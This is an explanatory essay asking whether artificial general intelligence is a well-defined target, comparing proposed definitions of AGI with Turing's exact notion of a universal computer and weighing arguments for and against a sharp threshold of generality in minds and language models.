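# Is artificial general intelligence a meaningful target? The comparison with universal computers, and universal search as a definition

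## What "artificial general intelligence" and "universal computer" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can handle a very wide range of problems, rather than one built for a single job such as playing chess. People disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the machine must do across it. Some companies have made AGI their stated goal, while some psychologists doubt that the phrase refers to anything.

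Much of the argument depends on a comparison with computers. The word "universal" seems close in meaning to "general", and it has an exact definition in computer science. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and a machine either has this property or lacks it. If "general" describes a similarly exact property, then AGI is a definite thing that someone could set out to build. Otherwise, "general" may only mean "good at a lot of things", with no particular threshold for how many.

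### The term and three definitions of it

The phrase spread through a book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). The editors wanted a name for work on broadly capable machines, when most of the field was working on what they called "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific tasks like diagnosing diseases or driving cars. Their provisional title was "Real AI". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls thinking this too controversial and asking friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the final title. It turned out later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races.

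The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, traces the popularity of the term "artificial general intelligence" to researchers who thought that projects like Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had drawn the field away from its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else's research. The term also had a link to psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single underlying quantity, the "g factor" of general intelligence, though others reject that explanation.

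Goertzel and Pennachin conceded that "general intelligence" was not a fully well-defined term. They loosely had in mind a system with some understanding of and control over itself, which could solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. They preferred the term to "human-level intelligence" because people are strong at some tasks and weak at others, which makes the human level hard to apply to a machine of a very different design. Four years after the book, Goertzel was still unhappy with the word "general", because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general".

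Definitions have multiplied since, and three of them are enough to show how far apart they lie.

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. They found that intelligence usually belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, that it has to do with success at some goal, and that it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Strictly, this defines intelligence and not AGI, but it includes breadth. It doesn't mention humans or set a minimum level, so a dog has some of this ability and a person has more.

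OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Using the labor market as the measure makes the definition fairly concrete, but also ties AGI to what people pay for, which changes from one century to the next. The word "most" allows large gaps in ability, and the wording doesn't rule out a collection of separate systems, each good at its own trade. More recently, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity without defining the term again.

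In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He reasons that the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so nobody can be sure of having built a fully general system until it matches everything brains have done. One test he proposes is to train a system on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In an interview in Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he adds the physical skill of athletes to the requirements.

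The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a system did nearly all office work better than people do but never produced a new scientific theory. It could meet OpenAI's definition but would fail Hassabis's. A system that equaled people at everything but surpassed them at nothing would meet Hassabis's definition and fail OpenAI's. On Legg and Hutter's definition, both would simply be fairly intelligent. According to Kantrowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI under-defined and wished people could agree that the field had already gone past it. Hassabis, asked about this in January 2026, flatly disagreed and put AGI five to ten years away. They disagree partly about the machines and partly about what "AGI" means.

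### What a universal computer is

"Universal", by contrast, has had a precise meaning since 1936, when the British mathematician Alan Turing defined it. His definition starts from the idea of a program, a list of instructions exact enough to follow without judgement. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a human clerk who has a book of rules, unlimited paper and no authority to depart from the rules in any detail.

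A Turing machine is a minimal model of the clerk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with an endless tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol or a blank. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For a given state and scanned symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The table of rules is the machine's program, and it determines everything the machine does.

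Adding two numbers takes only a few such rules. Each number is written as a row of 1s, with one more 1 than the number itself, so that zero has a mark too. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts with four 1s, a single 0 and five 1s on the tape. It erases the first 1, moves right to the 0 and changes it to a 1, which leaves a single row of nine 1s. It then returns to the left end, erases one more 1 and stops. The remaining eight 1s represent 7.

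This machine adds any two numbers, however large, and can do nothing else. Multiplication requires a different machine with a different table. A simple pocket calculator may have a dozen functions, but they are also fixed, in its circuits, and no sequence of key presses will make it play chess.

Turing also noticed that a table of rules is itself a string of symbols, so it can go on the tape. To encode it, he wrote each state as a D followed by as many As as the state's number, and each symbol as a D followed by some number of Cs. He then replaced the letters with digits, which turns a whole machine into one long number. For example, the first rule of the adding machine ("in state 1, seeing a 1, write 0, move right, go to state 2") becomes 313235311.

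Turing then described a machine that takes such a code as its input. One part of its tape holds the rules of the machine it is to imitate. Another part holds a running record of that machine's tape, position and state. The imitator reads the latest entry in the record, finds the rule that fits, applies it to write the next entry, and repeats. These steps only require finding, comparing and copying symbols, which an ordinary Turing machine can do with its own fixed table of rules. The same hardware can add when given the adding machine's code and multiply when given the code of a machine that multiplies. This is the universal Turing machine, which can run any program because it treats the program as data.

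A system is "Turing-complete" if it can compute anything a universal Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, and a phone or laptop would be too if it had unlimited memory.

A universal computer can compute every computable function, meaning it can answer every question that some definite step-by-step procedure can answer. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can carry out all such procedures. If they are right, no later invention will compute something that a universal machine could not. Some problems are still beyond all of these machines. Turing proved, for example, that no program can correctly decide, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0.

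The guarantee also leaves out much that matters in practice. In 1950 Turing argued that asking whether any imaginable digital computer could pass for a person in conversation amounts to asking whether one particular computer could, provided it meets three demanding conditions: it has adequate storage, its speed is suitably increased, and it is given an appropriate program.

Storage and speed are the more familiar limits. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits, roughly 20 kilobytes, and could not do a job that needed more, even though its design was universal. For some computable functions, no hardware would ever be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a computation may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. The theory deliberately ignores these limits, so that no function counts as uncomputable merely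 because time or paper ran out.

Turing noted that the computer must be "programmed afresh" for each new machine it is to mimic. He described writing the program by asking a person how the job is done and translating the answer into a table of instructions. A universal machine will run a program for translating Chinese or proving theorems if one exists and somebody loads it, but its universality doesn't help anyone find such a program.

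### Program length and Kolmogorov complexity

A program for a particular machine can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, and its length is the number of these binary digits, or bits. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidates that a blind search would have to consider. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million digits that repeat 01 to the end have a very low complexity, because a short program can print 01 half a million times. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

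These lengths depend on the reference machine, the particular universal machine for which the programs are written. A task that takes one instruction on one machine may take fifty on another. But because both machines are universal, a program of some fixed length c lets the first run anything written for the second, so an object's complexity on the first machine is at most its complexity on the second plus c. This constant hardly matters for very complex objects, but it can far exceed the complexity of simple ones, and no reference machine is the obviously correct choice. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Finding a short program shows that the complexity is no higher than that program's length, but there is no general way to prove that no shorter one exists.

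A short program can still be slow. A few pages of code are enough to play the board game Go perfectly, by following every possible continuation to the end and choosing the best. But Hassabis and Manyika put the number of possible positions at about 10¹⁷⁰, so no computer will ever finish the search.

### Three senses of "can"

In principle, a computer can play perfect Go. Every Turing-complete machine can run the few pages of code required, including the Manchester computer of 1950, if it has enough added storage and time. With given resources, meaning the hardware and time actually available, no computer can play perfectly, but computers can play extremely well. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 by examining only the lines of play that seemed promising.

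Systems also differ in what they can learn to do without people supplying the method. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. People had still chosen the game, written down its rules and designed a learning procedure suited to board games, so learning without help is a matter of degree.

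People who argue about AGI often shift between these senses. The universality of computers concerns only what a machine can do in principle. OpenAI's definition concerns what systems do with real resources, whether they learned the work or were programmed to do it. Legg and Hutter's definition also concerns achievement, though they regard learning as implicit, since an agent could hardly succeed across many environments without it. Hassabis puts learning at the center, telling Kantrowitz that "when we say general, we mean general learning".

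Hassabis also connects this definition with Turing's machine, a step that the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, would not accept. Hassabis tells Manyika that the brain is roughly a biological Turing machine, and so "in theory, it could learn anything that is computable". In theory, a universal machine can run any program it is given. But learning means finding the right program when nobody has provided it, and the definition of a universal machine doesn't imply that it can do that.

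## The argument that generality has a threshold, as computation does

Several people have argued that minds, like computers, have a threshold of generality. A mind below the threshold can deal only with the kinds of problem it is equipped for, while one above it can in principle deal with any problem, much as a Turing-complete machine can run any program.

### The argument in six steps

Thane Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), an essay for people who work on AI safety, gives the most explicit version of this argument, which is roughly as follows.

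1. Some important capabilities are all-or-nothing. A Turing-complete system can model any computable system, including every other Turing-complete one. A system that falls just short cannot.
2. Some capabilities also have only one correct form. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning under uncertainty lead to the standard rules of probability, so every reasoner that meets the requirements will follow the same rules.
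3. Human understanding is Turing-complete. People can imagine and model any mathematical object. They can also group complicated objects into simpler ones, as a chess player comes to see a long sequence of moves as a strategy.
4. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, then people can understand any system and solve problems in any environment. Limits on memory and speed are only matters of quantity, and pen and paper can extend them.
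5. Any agent in the physical world needs this ability. The world is too big to fit in the agent's mind, so the agent has to rely on simplified descriptions, and it can't know in advance what they will have to cover. Chemistry and geopolitics follow very different rules.
6. General intelligence is therefore a single property, which a system either has or lacks, "with nothing in-between".

Step 1 is correct, so nobody can dismiss the idea of a threshold out of hand. Step 2 helps the argument less than it seems to, because a reasoner can be closer to the correct rules or further from them. People, for example, reason badly about probability in well-known ways and still get through life. Step 5 is hard to accept as it stands. Ruthenis doubts that other animals have general intelligence, yet wolves and octopuses live in the same oversized world and seem to manage with simplified descriptions of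 a small part of it.

Steps 3 and 4 concern what people can represent, and someone can represent a situation without knowing what to do about it. Ruthenis addressed this gap in the comments under the essay, where he wrote that a universally capable system needs two parts. One part constructs arbitrary mathematical objects to describe new environments, and it has to be Turing-complete. The other is an algorithm that can plan with any of those objects. He reserves the name "general intelligence" for this planning algorithm. It can't work without the Turing-complete part, and he concludes that its all-or-nothing character "is inherited from the binariness of Turing-completeness".

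Ruthenis's example is tic-tac-toe. Suppose you have completely forgotten the game. Someone explains the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play against a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily. You might play some practice games in your head, but he doubts that you would begin them with random moves. You would look over the rules first and notice, for instance, that the center square is a good one to take. A person can plan from a description alone, while an animal has to eat a new fruit to find out whether it is good. Ruthenis thinks the ability to plan this way has a threshold.

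But something can have an all-or-nothing prerequisite and still vary by degree. Cars need engines, for example, but cars with engines have very different top speeds. Similarly, a planner that accepts every possible description might plan very well with some and very badly with others. Ruthenis could answer that he only means the ability to accept them all. That would be all-or-nothing, but so is any property with the word "all" in its definition, because one exception is enough to lose it. Crossing such a threshold may make little practical difference, as few clients would notice whether a translator knew every language or every language but one.

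A small addition to a machine can make it Turing-complete, taking it from a very limited range of computations to the whole range. The threshold argument depends on something similar being true of planning. Turing proved the result for computation, but the essay contains no comparable proof for planning, and the step from 5 to 6 depends on one.

### Goals in place of programs

The entrepreneur Liron Shapira has proposed a version of the argument based on goals. He calls an AI "goal-complete" if it can take any goal as input and act effectively to steer the future toward it. A goal-complete AI could do the work of any other AI once it was given that AI's goal, just as a universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine.

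Shapira's main example is video games. The 1976 arcade game Breakout had no software. Its circuit board could only move a ball around a screen, and a different game needed a different board. By the early 1980s, games such as Pac-Man ran as programs on general-purpose chips, and the same kind of chip is now in microwave ovens and electric toothbrushes. Shapira argues that an insightful observer could have predicted this shift, since a game is a set of instructions for processing information and a general chip can follow any such instructions. He compares the AI systems of his time to the Breakout board and expects general goal-seeking systems to replace them for similar reasons.

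The history is right, but a program specifies what the chip does at every step, while a goal describes only the result. Moving games to general chips made them cheaper to produce and easier to change, but people still had to write each one. A goal-complete system would have to do that work itself, and the history of chips offers no evidence that some threshold makes this possible.

An engineer who had worked on embedded computers in household products raised a more practical doubt. General chips displaced dedicated circuits partly because they are very reliable, so a manufacturer loses little by using one for a simple job. AI systems were much less reliable, and the engineer expected companies to strip a general system down to a narrow one before letting it control a machine. Shapira replied that he saw no reason for goal-complete systems to be less reliable than narrow ones, and that they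 would perform better. He conceded that dedicated hardware survives for tasks like Bitcoin mining, which repeat one calculation endlessly, but he thought a goal-complete AI would design such hardware when it needed it. Either of them could be right about what companies will buy even if there is no threshold, because a general design can win in the market by being somewhat better at most things.

A third objection is that the definition of goal-completeness depends entirely on the word "effectively". An agent that keeps acting at random will eventually reach any possible goal, provided that none of its mistakes is irreversible. If goal-completeness only required accepting every goal and eventually reaching it, this agent would be goal-complete.

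Shapira agreed that an agent this slow is a degenerate case. He compared it to a Turing machine that simply lists all possible outputs, and suggested that people who worry about the random agent should worry equally about whether that machine counts as a universal computer. The comparison fails because, as one critic answered, a universal machine has to stop on the correct output, and listing every output doesn't do that. Shapira still considered the term "general intelligence" useful, because humans and a few other powerful optimizers, such as natural selection, form a cluster well apart from other animals and narrow AI.

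The definition of a universal computer ignores speed, but speed is most of what matters in achieving goals. Suppose a random agent tries to open a combination lock by entering one code per second. A six-digit lock will take it about twelve days on average, and a twelve-digit lock about 32,000 years. The random agent qualifies as general if the definition ignores time. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how long is too long, and systems will fall at every point along the scale. Shapira's clusters may well exist, but people find the gaps between clusters by looking at the particular systems around them, and someone could still build a system that falls in a gap.

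### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, had argued for a similar threshold in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, includes the relevant passages. Deutsch thinks people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that has an explanation. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that human brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, as chimpanzees are unable to understand quantum theory.

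Deutsch answers that if what we lack is speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He says that the alternative, that we lack something no machine could supply, amounts to claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

The second half of the dilemma assumes what he set out to show. Something humans can never understand would be inexplicable only if humans could follow every explanation, which Rees doubted. We can't easily check this by looking for exceptions either, because, as one participant in the discussion remarked, a human can't think of an example of something humans can't think of.

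The first half relies on pencil and paper, as Ruthenis's step 4 does, and it treats two meanings of "understand" as one. A patient person with enough paper can carry out any program, as Turing's clerk does. Another participant pointed out that, with unlimited time and an endless notebook, this person could probably calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which has a short definition but grows so fast that even small inputs give enormous results. The person would have the right digits but be unable to explain them. Deutsch's defenders replied, correctly, that he never equated computing with explaining. But then the universality of computers does not support the universality of explainers, which needs a separate argument.

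Deutsch came close to saying this himself in *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, when Patel asked him why AGIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. He said that brains are Turing-complete, so their hardware differs from any other computer's only in speed and memory, which technology can extend. He also guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind, although installing one would take intricate changes to its neurons. If so, apes passed the computing threshold long ago, and it can't be what separates them from us. The difference, and therefore the second threshold, must be in the software. In the book Deutsch says that AI will arrive "in a jump to universality", but he presents the reasons as a guess and admits that "we have little explanation" of the abilities involved.

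Patel raised two objections to Deutsch's view. The first was that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, which meant that they couldn't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could all learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, apart from people with actual brain damage. He blamed culture and motivation, and compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch answered that some trait nobody has identified might lead adults to treat both twins alike. That is a weak reply, since an unknown cause could explain away almost any finding. But the twin studies don't refute him, because they concern how well people actually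 do, and his claim is about what people could do in principle.

The other difficulty is that some animal behavior looks creative. Patel gave the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door, though it has never seen anyone do it that way. He thought this looked like a limited form of creativity, but Deutsch thought it was instinct. Deutsch said that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest is always dodging trees in a pattern it has never met before, and that its genes contain a program sophisticated enough to handle this. He added that neither animal can tell a story. He may be right, but if no clever animal behavior can count as a little creativity, it is hard to see what could show that creativity comes in degrees.

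Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticize the guesses. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?*, a blog post about Deutsch's essay in the magazine Aeon, accepts much of this but objects that any set of facts allows countless hypotheses, and a Popperian still needs some way to decide which ones to try. A mind that could state every explanation might still never come across the good ones.

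### The comparison with ENIAC

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, AI researchers with long careers at Google, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that AI had already crossed the threshold. They compared the language models of the day with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to program, and it had very little memory. But it could repeat instructions in loops and choose between instructions depending on earlier results. The differential analyzer, an older machine for solving a certain type of equation, could do neither. Later computers were better than ENIAC in nearly every way, but they were no more general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on models like ChatGPT the same way, as flawed early examples of AGI.

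Their comparison has one clear advantage over the others. It doesn't require the first general system to be impressive, so the many mistakes those models made are no evidence against it. Its weak point is that it's hard to tell whether a system has crossed the threshold. An engineer can check whether a computer is general by showing how to build a universal machine out of its instructions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had no such check for intelligence, so they relied on how many topics, tasks and languages the models could handle, all of which are matters of degree. In the same year Ruthenis, who took the comparison with computers just as seriously, put the chance that GPT-4 was even a weak AGI at under 2%. They were looking at much the same machines, so the comparison evidently isn't enough to determine which side of the threshold a machine is on.

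### A low threshold, and one that computers passed long ago

Very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbors, which makes eight possible patterns. The next value is 1 for the patterns 110, 101, 011, 010 and 001, and 0 for the other three. With the right starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. A computer can also be Turing-complete with a single instruction, such as "subtract one number from another, and jump to a different place in the program if the result isn't positive".

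In a long comment on Ruthenis's essay, cfoster0 objected mainly that if cognition is like computation, its threshold may be just as low, and we may have crossed it decades ago without much happening. General-purpose computers have been Turing-complete since the 1940s. Programmers have often combined them with general planning methods, and theorists have described AIXI, an idealized agent that plans with every computable model of its environment. According to cfoster0, none of this improved results nearly as much as better knowledge and better methods for particular tasks did.

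Ruthenis replied that he means "a Turing-complete system for manipulating some specific representations", namely the concepts and rules of thumb in a rich model of the world. A Turing-complete part somewhere inside a system isn't enough, since a phone has one but doesn't use it to think about the world. He thinks the general algorithm appears only once a system has built up a critical mass of these concepts and rules. He added that if the algorithm were useful without them, programmers would have discovered it in the last century and would be using it for everything.

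This answers the objection but weakens the case for a threshold. As cfoster0 pointed out, if the algorithm needs a great deal of knowledge to be useful, then many animals may already have it and merely know less than we do. Ruthenis granted that this was possible. But knowledge builds up gradually, so if it accounts for most of the difference in ability, then ability should rise gradually too, even if the algorithm is all-or-nothing.

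They also disagreed about why humans are so far ahead of other animals. According to cfoster0, the reason is language and culture, which let people pool what they learn over many generations. Ruthenis answered that language and culture are impossible without general intelligence, so the two explanations are equivalent. Another commenter wondered why, if no special ability was necessary, so few species have developed even a primitive culture. Someone else suggested the reason might be hands, which let humans make tools. Humans are the only species to have advanced this far, and they have language, hands and large brains all at once. This single case can't show which of these mattered, or whether any of them involved a threshold.

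The six steps therefore support only fairly modest conclusions. Some capabilities are all-or-nothing, and a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program. Idealized brains may also be universal computers, as some researchers have proved of certain language models. None of this shows that the ability to find good plans or explanations is all-or-nothing too.

### Smooth growth with a sharp turn in it

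People seem to differ by degrees. One reader of the essay could see a sharp line between Turing-complete minds and lesser ones only by imagining minds with infinite memory. In actual minds, the reader saw continuous differences in memory and speed, and differences in accumulated knowledge that were less smooth but still not all-or-nothing. Writing, for example, let people handle ideas that had been too complex for them before. The reader went back and forth between concluding that humans aren't Turing-complete and that most animals are.

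Ruthenis agrees about the differences but doesn't think they affect generality. Two minds may run the same general algorithm while one has more computing power for it, uses it more often, or is better at overriding instinct. The effects of generality can also come late. People with modern brains hunted and gathered for many thousands of years before they built cities. This is consistent, but it means that a gradual record of achievement can never count against the threshold.

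A commenter on the Conscious Entities post suggested that generality might be reached gradually. Suppose engineers build many specialized problem-solvers and add a component that chooses which one to use. It sometimes chooses wrongly, and occasionally a solver works on a problem it wasn't meant for. The engineers then add another component to notice and remember these unexpected successes. Each addition is small, yet at some point an outsider could no longer tell the collection from a general intelligence. Another commenter objected that how a system gets its results also matters, and that evolution can hardly have given us separate solvers for government and mathematics. That is a reasonable point about people, but it doesn't show that engineers couldn't reach generality by small additions.

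Smooth growth and sharp thresholds can also occur together. Another comment on Ruthenis's essay gave the example of a geometric series, a sum in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio r. If the first term is a, the endless sum a + ar + ar² + … equals a/(1 − r) as long as r is between 0 and 1. As r rises in equal steps from 0.5, the total grows from 2a to 2.5a at 0.6, about 3.3a at 0.7, 5a at 0.8 and 10a at 0.9. The threshold is at r = 1, where the total is no longer finite.

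Suppose each new idea leads, on average, to r further ideas. If r is below 1, every line of thought eventually dies out, though it may go a long way first. If r is 1 or more, thinking can keep itself going. Ruthenis made a similar argument to a different critic, who accepted that universality is all-or-nothing but expected no jump in ability when a system acquires it. Ruthenis argued that a universal system becomes self-sustaining because it can build new concepts on top of its own earlier ones, with no outside teacher to correct it. The critic agreed that this kind of feedback might have a threshold, but saw no reason to think such feedback would be much more powerful than what already exists, such as better AI helping researchers to build better AI.

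How sharp this threshold looks depends on how long the process runs. After 20 rounds, ratios of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give totals of about 9a, 20a and 57a, which are too close to suggest different kinds of mind. After 100 rounds, the totals are about 10a, 100a and 138,000a. So a threshold of this sort could exist without showing up in any short test. It also differs from the threshold in step 6, because it separates systems by how far their own ideas carry them, and a system just below it might solve almost everything that a system just above it solves.

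### Telling a threshold from a slope

If there were no threshold, Ruthenis would expect animals to differ more in how they think. We might watch octopuses do things that plainly benefited them and never be able to work out why, and much of the universe would baffle us in the same way. But people seem able to make sense of any animal, which he takes as a sign that human minds are fully general. cfoster0 explained this without a threshold, arguing that anything that works reliably does so through some regular mechanism, so enough generations of patient observers will eventually figure it out. Both views predict the world we see, so it is poor evidence for either.

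Tests of AI systems should be more informative, because engineers can build a series of systems, each a little more capable than the last. One commenter predicted that "fluid intelligence", the ability to work out unfamiliar patterns rather than recall familiar ones, would rise steadily across such a series. If there were a threshold, it should instead leap from almost nothing to the human level.

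However, scoring only finished tasks can make steady improvement look like a threshold. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Scoring the individual steps would show only a small, steady improvement.

Ruthenis considered training a system on everything people knew up to some date and asking it to make the discoveries that came afterwards. He objected that with a gap of a few years, the system might succeed by combining two known ideas that no one person happened to know both of, and that with a gap of eighty years, only a genius could pass. Hassabis's general relativity test has the second problem, since almost every human would fail it.

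His suggested way around this was to pick an obscure branch of mathematics and lead the system through the later discoveries one at a time. Each step would be small, but there would be too many to cover at once, so the system would have to build on its own earlier results. This test comes close to measuring what separates a universal computer from a lesser one. More paper doesn't help a pocket calculator, but it lets a universal machine do things it couldn't do before. A useful experiment would therefore give each system in the series more and more time and paper, and record where it stops making progress. If generality increases gradually, each better system will get a little further before it stops. If there is a threshold, one system will get stuck however long it has, and the next better system will never get stuck. If the geometric series is the right picture, the stopping points will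 spread out faster and faster before they disappear.

Deutsch would reject all of these tests. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his response to a test Altman had proposed for a future model, GPT-8. Deutsch said nobody can test for AGI as they would test software. He said we know from people's stories that they are general intelligences, and above all from how they choose what to care about. If he is right, the threshold may exist, but engineers could not use any measurement of performance to determine that they had reached it.

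Even for people who accept such tests, the experiment has two practical weaknesses. Whoever guides the system from one discovery to the next may unintentionally supply the important ideas. And every experiment has to end, so a test of five hundred steps can't distinguish a system that would get stuck after a thousand from one that would never get stuck.

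## Whether brains and language models are universal computers

The case for a threshold relied on the assumption that people are universal computers, or close to it. In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about that assumption, and one of them applied it to language models too.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI researcher, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because brains lack the speed and memory to explore a tree of possible moves. In an earlier talk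 in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any practical, finite system must specialize to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he claimed, as in his conversation with Manyika, that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called both human brains and foundation models (the large, broadly trained models behind products like ChatGPT) "approximate Turing Machines". As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

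LeCun replied that he and Hassabis mostly disagreed about words. He accepted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper is Turing-complete. But according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, he called the brain highly inefficient at most computational problems and said it can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

So LeCun and Hassabis agree about what a person can compute in principle. LeCun's complaint is about what brains do with the time and memory they have, so a theorem that assumes unlimited time and memory doesn't refute it. However, the words "approximate" and "learning" in Hassabis's claim need a closer look.

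### What "approximate" can mean

No physical device is strictly Turing-complete, because its memory is finite. Suppose a device reads a long string of 0s and 1s, then a second string, and has to report whether they are the same. After reading the first string, it must be in a different state for each possible string. A device with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states, but there are 2¹⁰¹ strings of 101 bits, so at least two of those strings leave it in the same state and it can't tell them apart. A device with more memory can handle longer strings, but it still fails once they are long enough.

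People reasonably call a laptop a universal computer, even though its memory is finite. Its processor does the job of a Turing machine's table of rules, and its memory serves as a tape that the owner can extend by adding disks. An "approximate Turing machine" can therefore mean a fixed controller that could run any program if somebody kept supplying it with memory. A person with pen and paper fits this description. A person without them is a much poorer approximation and finds even long division difficult.

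Unlike a Turing machine, people also make mistakes, but an unreliable controller can come close to a reliable one by repeating its work. For example, someone who gets one step in a thousand wrong can still complete a million-step calculation correctly about 99% of the time by doing every step five times and taking the majority answer, provided the mistakes are independent.

All this shows that a person can imitate a Turing machine, but not that a Turing machine can imitate a person. Hassabis needs the second claim too if the brain is to prove that AGI is possible on a computer. The usual argument for it is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay defending the view that AGI is impossible, rejects this argument. The Church-Turing thesis, in its classical form, is about an idealized human following a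 procedure. Whether a computer can reproduce everything that goes on in a brain is a separate question about physics.

The essay's own argument is that AGI would require modeling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. That would be decisive if copying the brain were the only way to match its abilities, but AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go without modeling the champion's neurons. To rule out AGI this way, one would have to find human abilities that no machine built differently from the brain could match.

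### What writing out the steps adds

The question is easier to study in language models than in brains, because engineers know exactly what arithmetic the models perform. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network that reads text and produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The most text a transformer can read at once is its context window. It passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it performs the same number of successive operations per token for a hard question as for an easy one.

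A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Each token it writes is added to its input, so the network can continue from its earlier work. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps, depending on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n.

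| Intermediate steps | Steps when n = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. It almost certainly can't always tell whether a network of one-way streets connects two places. |
| About log n | About 10 | Slightly more at best, and still not the street problem |
| About n | About 1,000 | Anything a finite automaton can do, meaning a machine with a fixed set of states and no tape |
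| A fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | With the power as high as needed, exactly the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, including the street problem |

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol the machine is now scanning, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the current position. It then looks up the symbol the machine wrote the last time it was at that position.

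The proof assumes an idealized network. The numbers inside it need more bits as the text gets longer, though doubling the text adds only a fixed number of bits. Attention, the mechanism that picks out which earlier tokens to use, has to weight some of them equally and ignore the rest completely. The proof also changes a few details of the standard design, such as how each layer rescales its input. A polynomial number of steps is only enough for polynomial-time problems, so computing everything computable would require removing the limit on steps. Merrill and Sabharwal think that even a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

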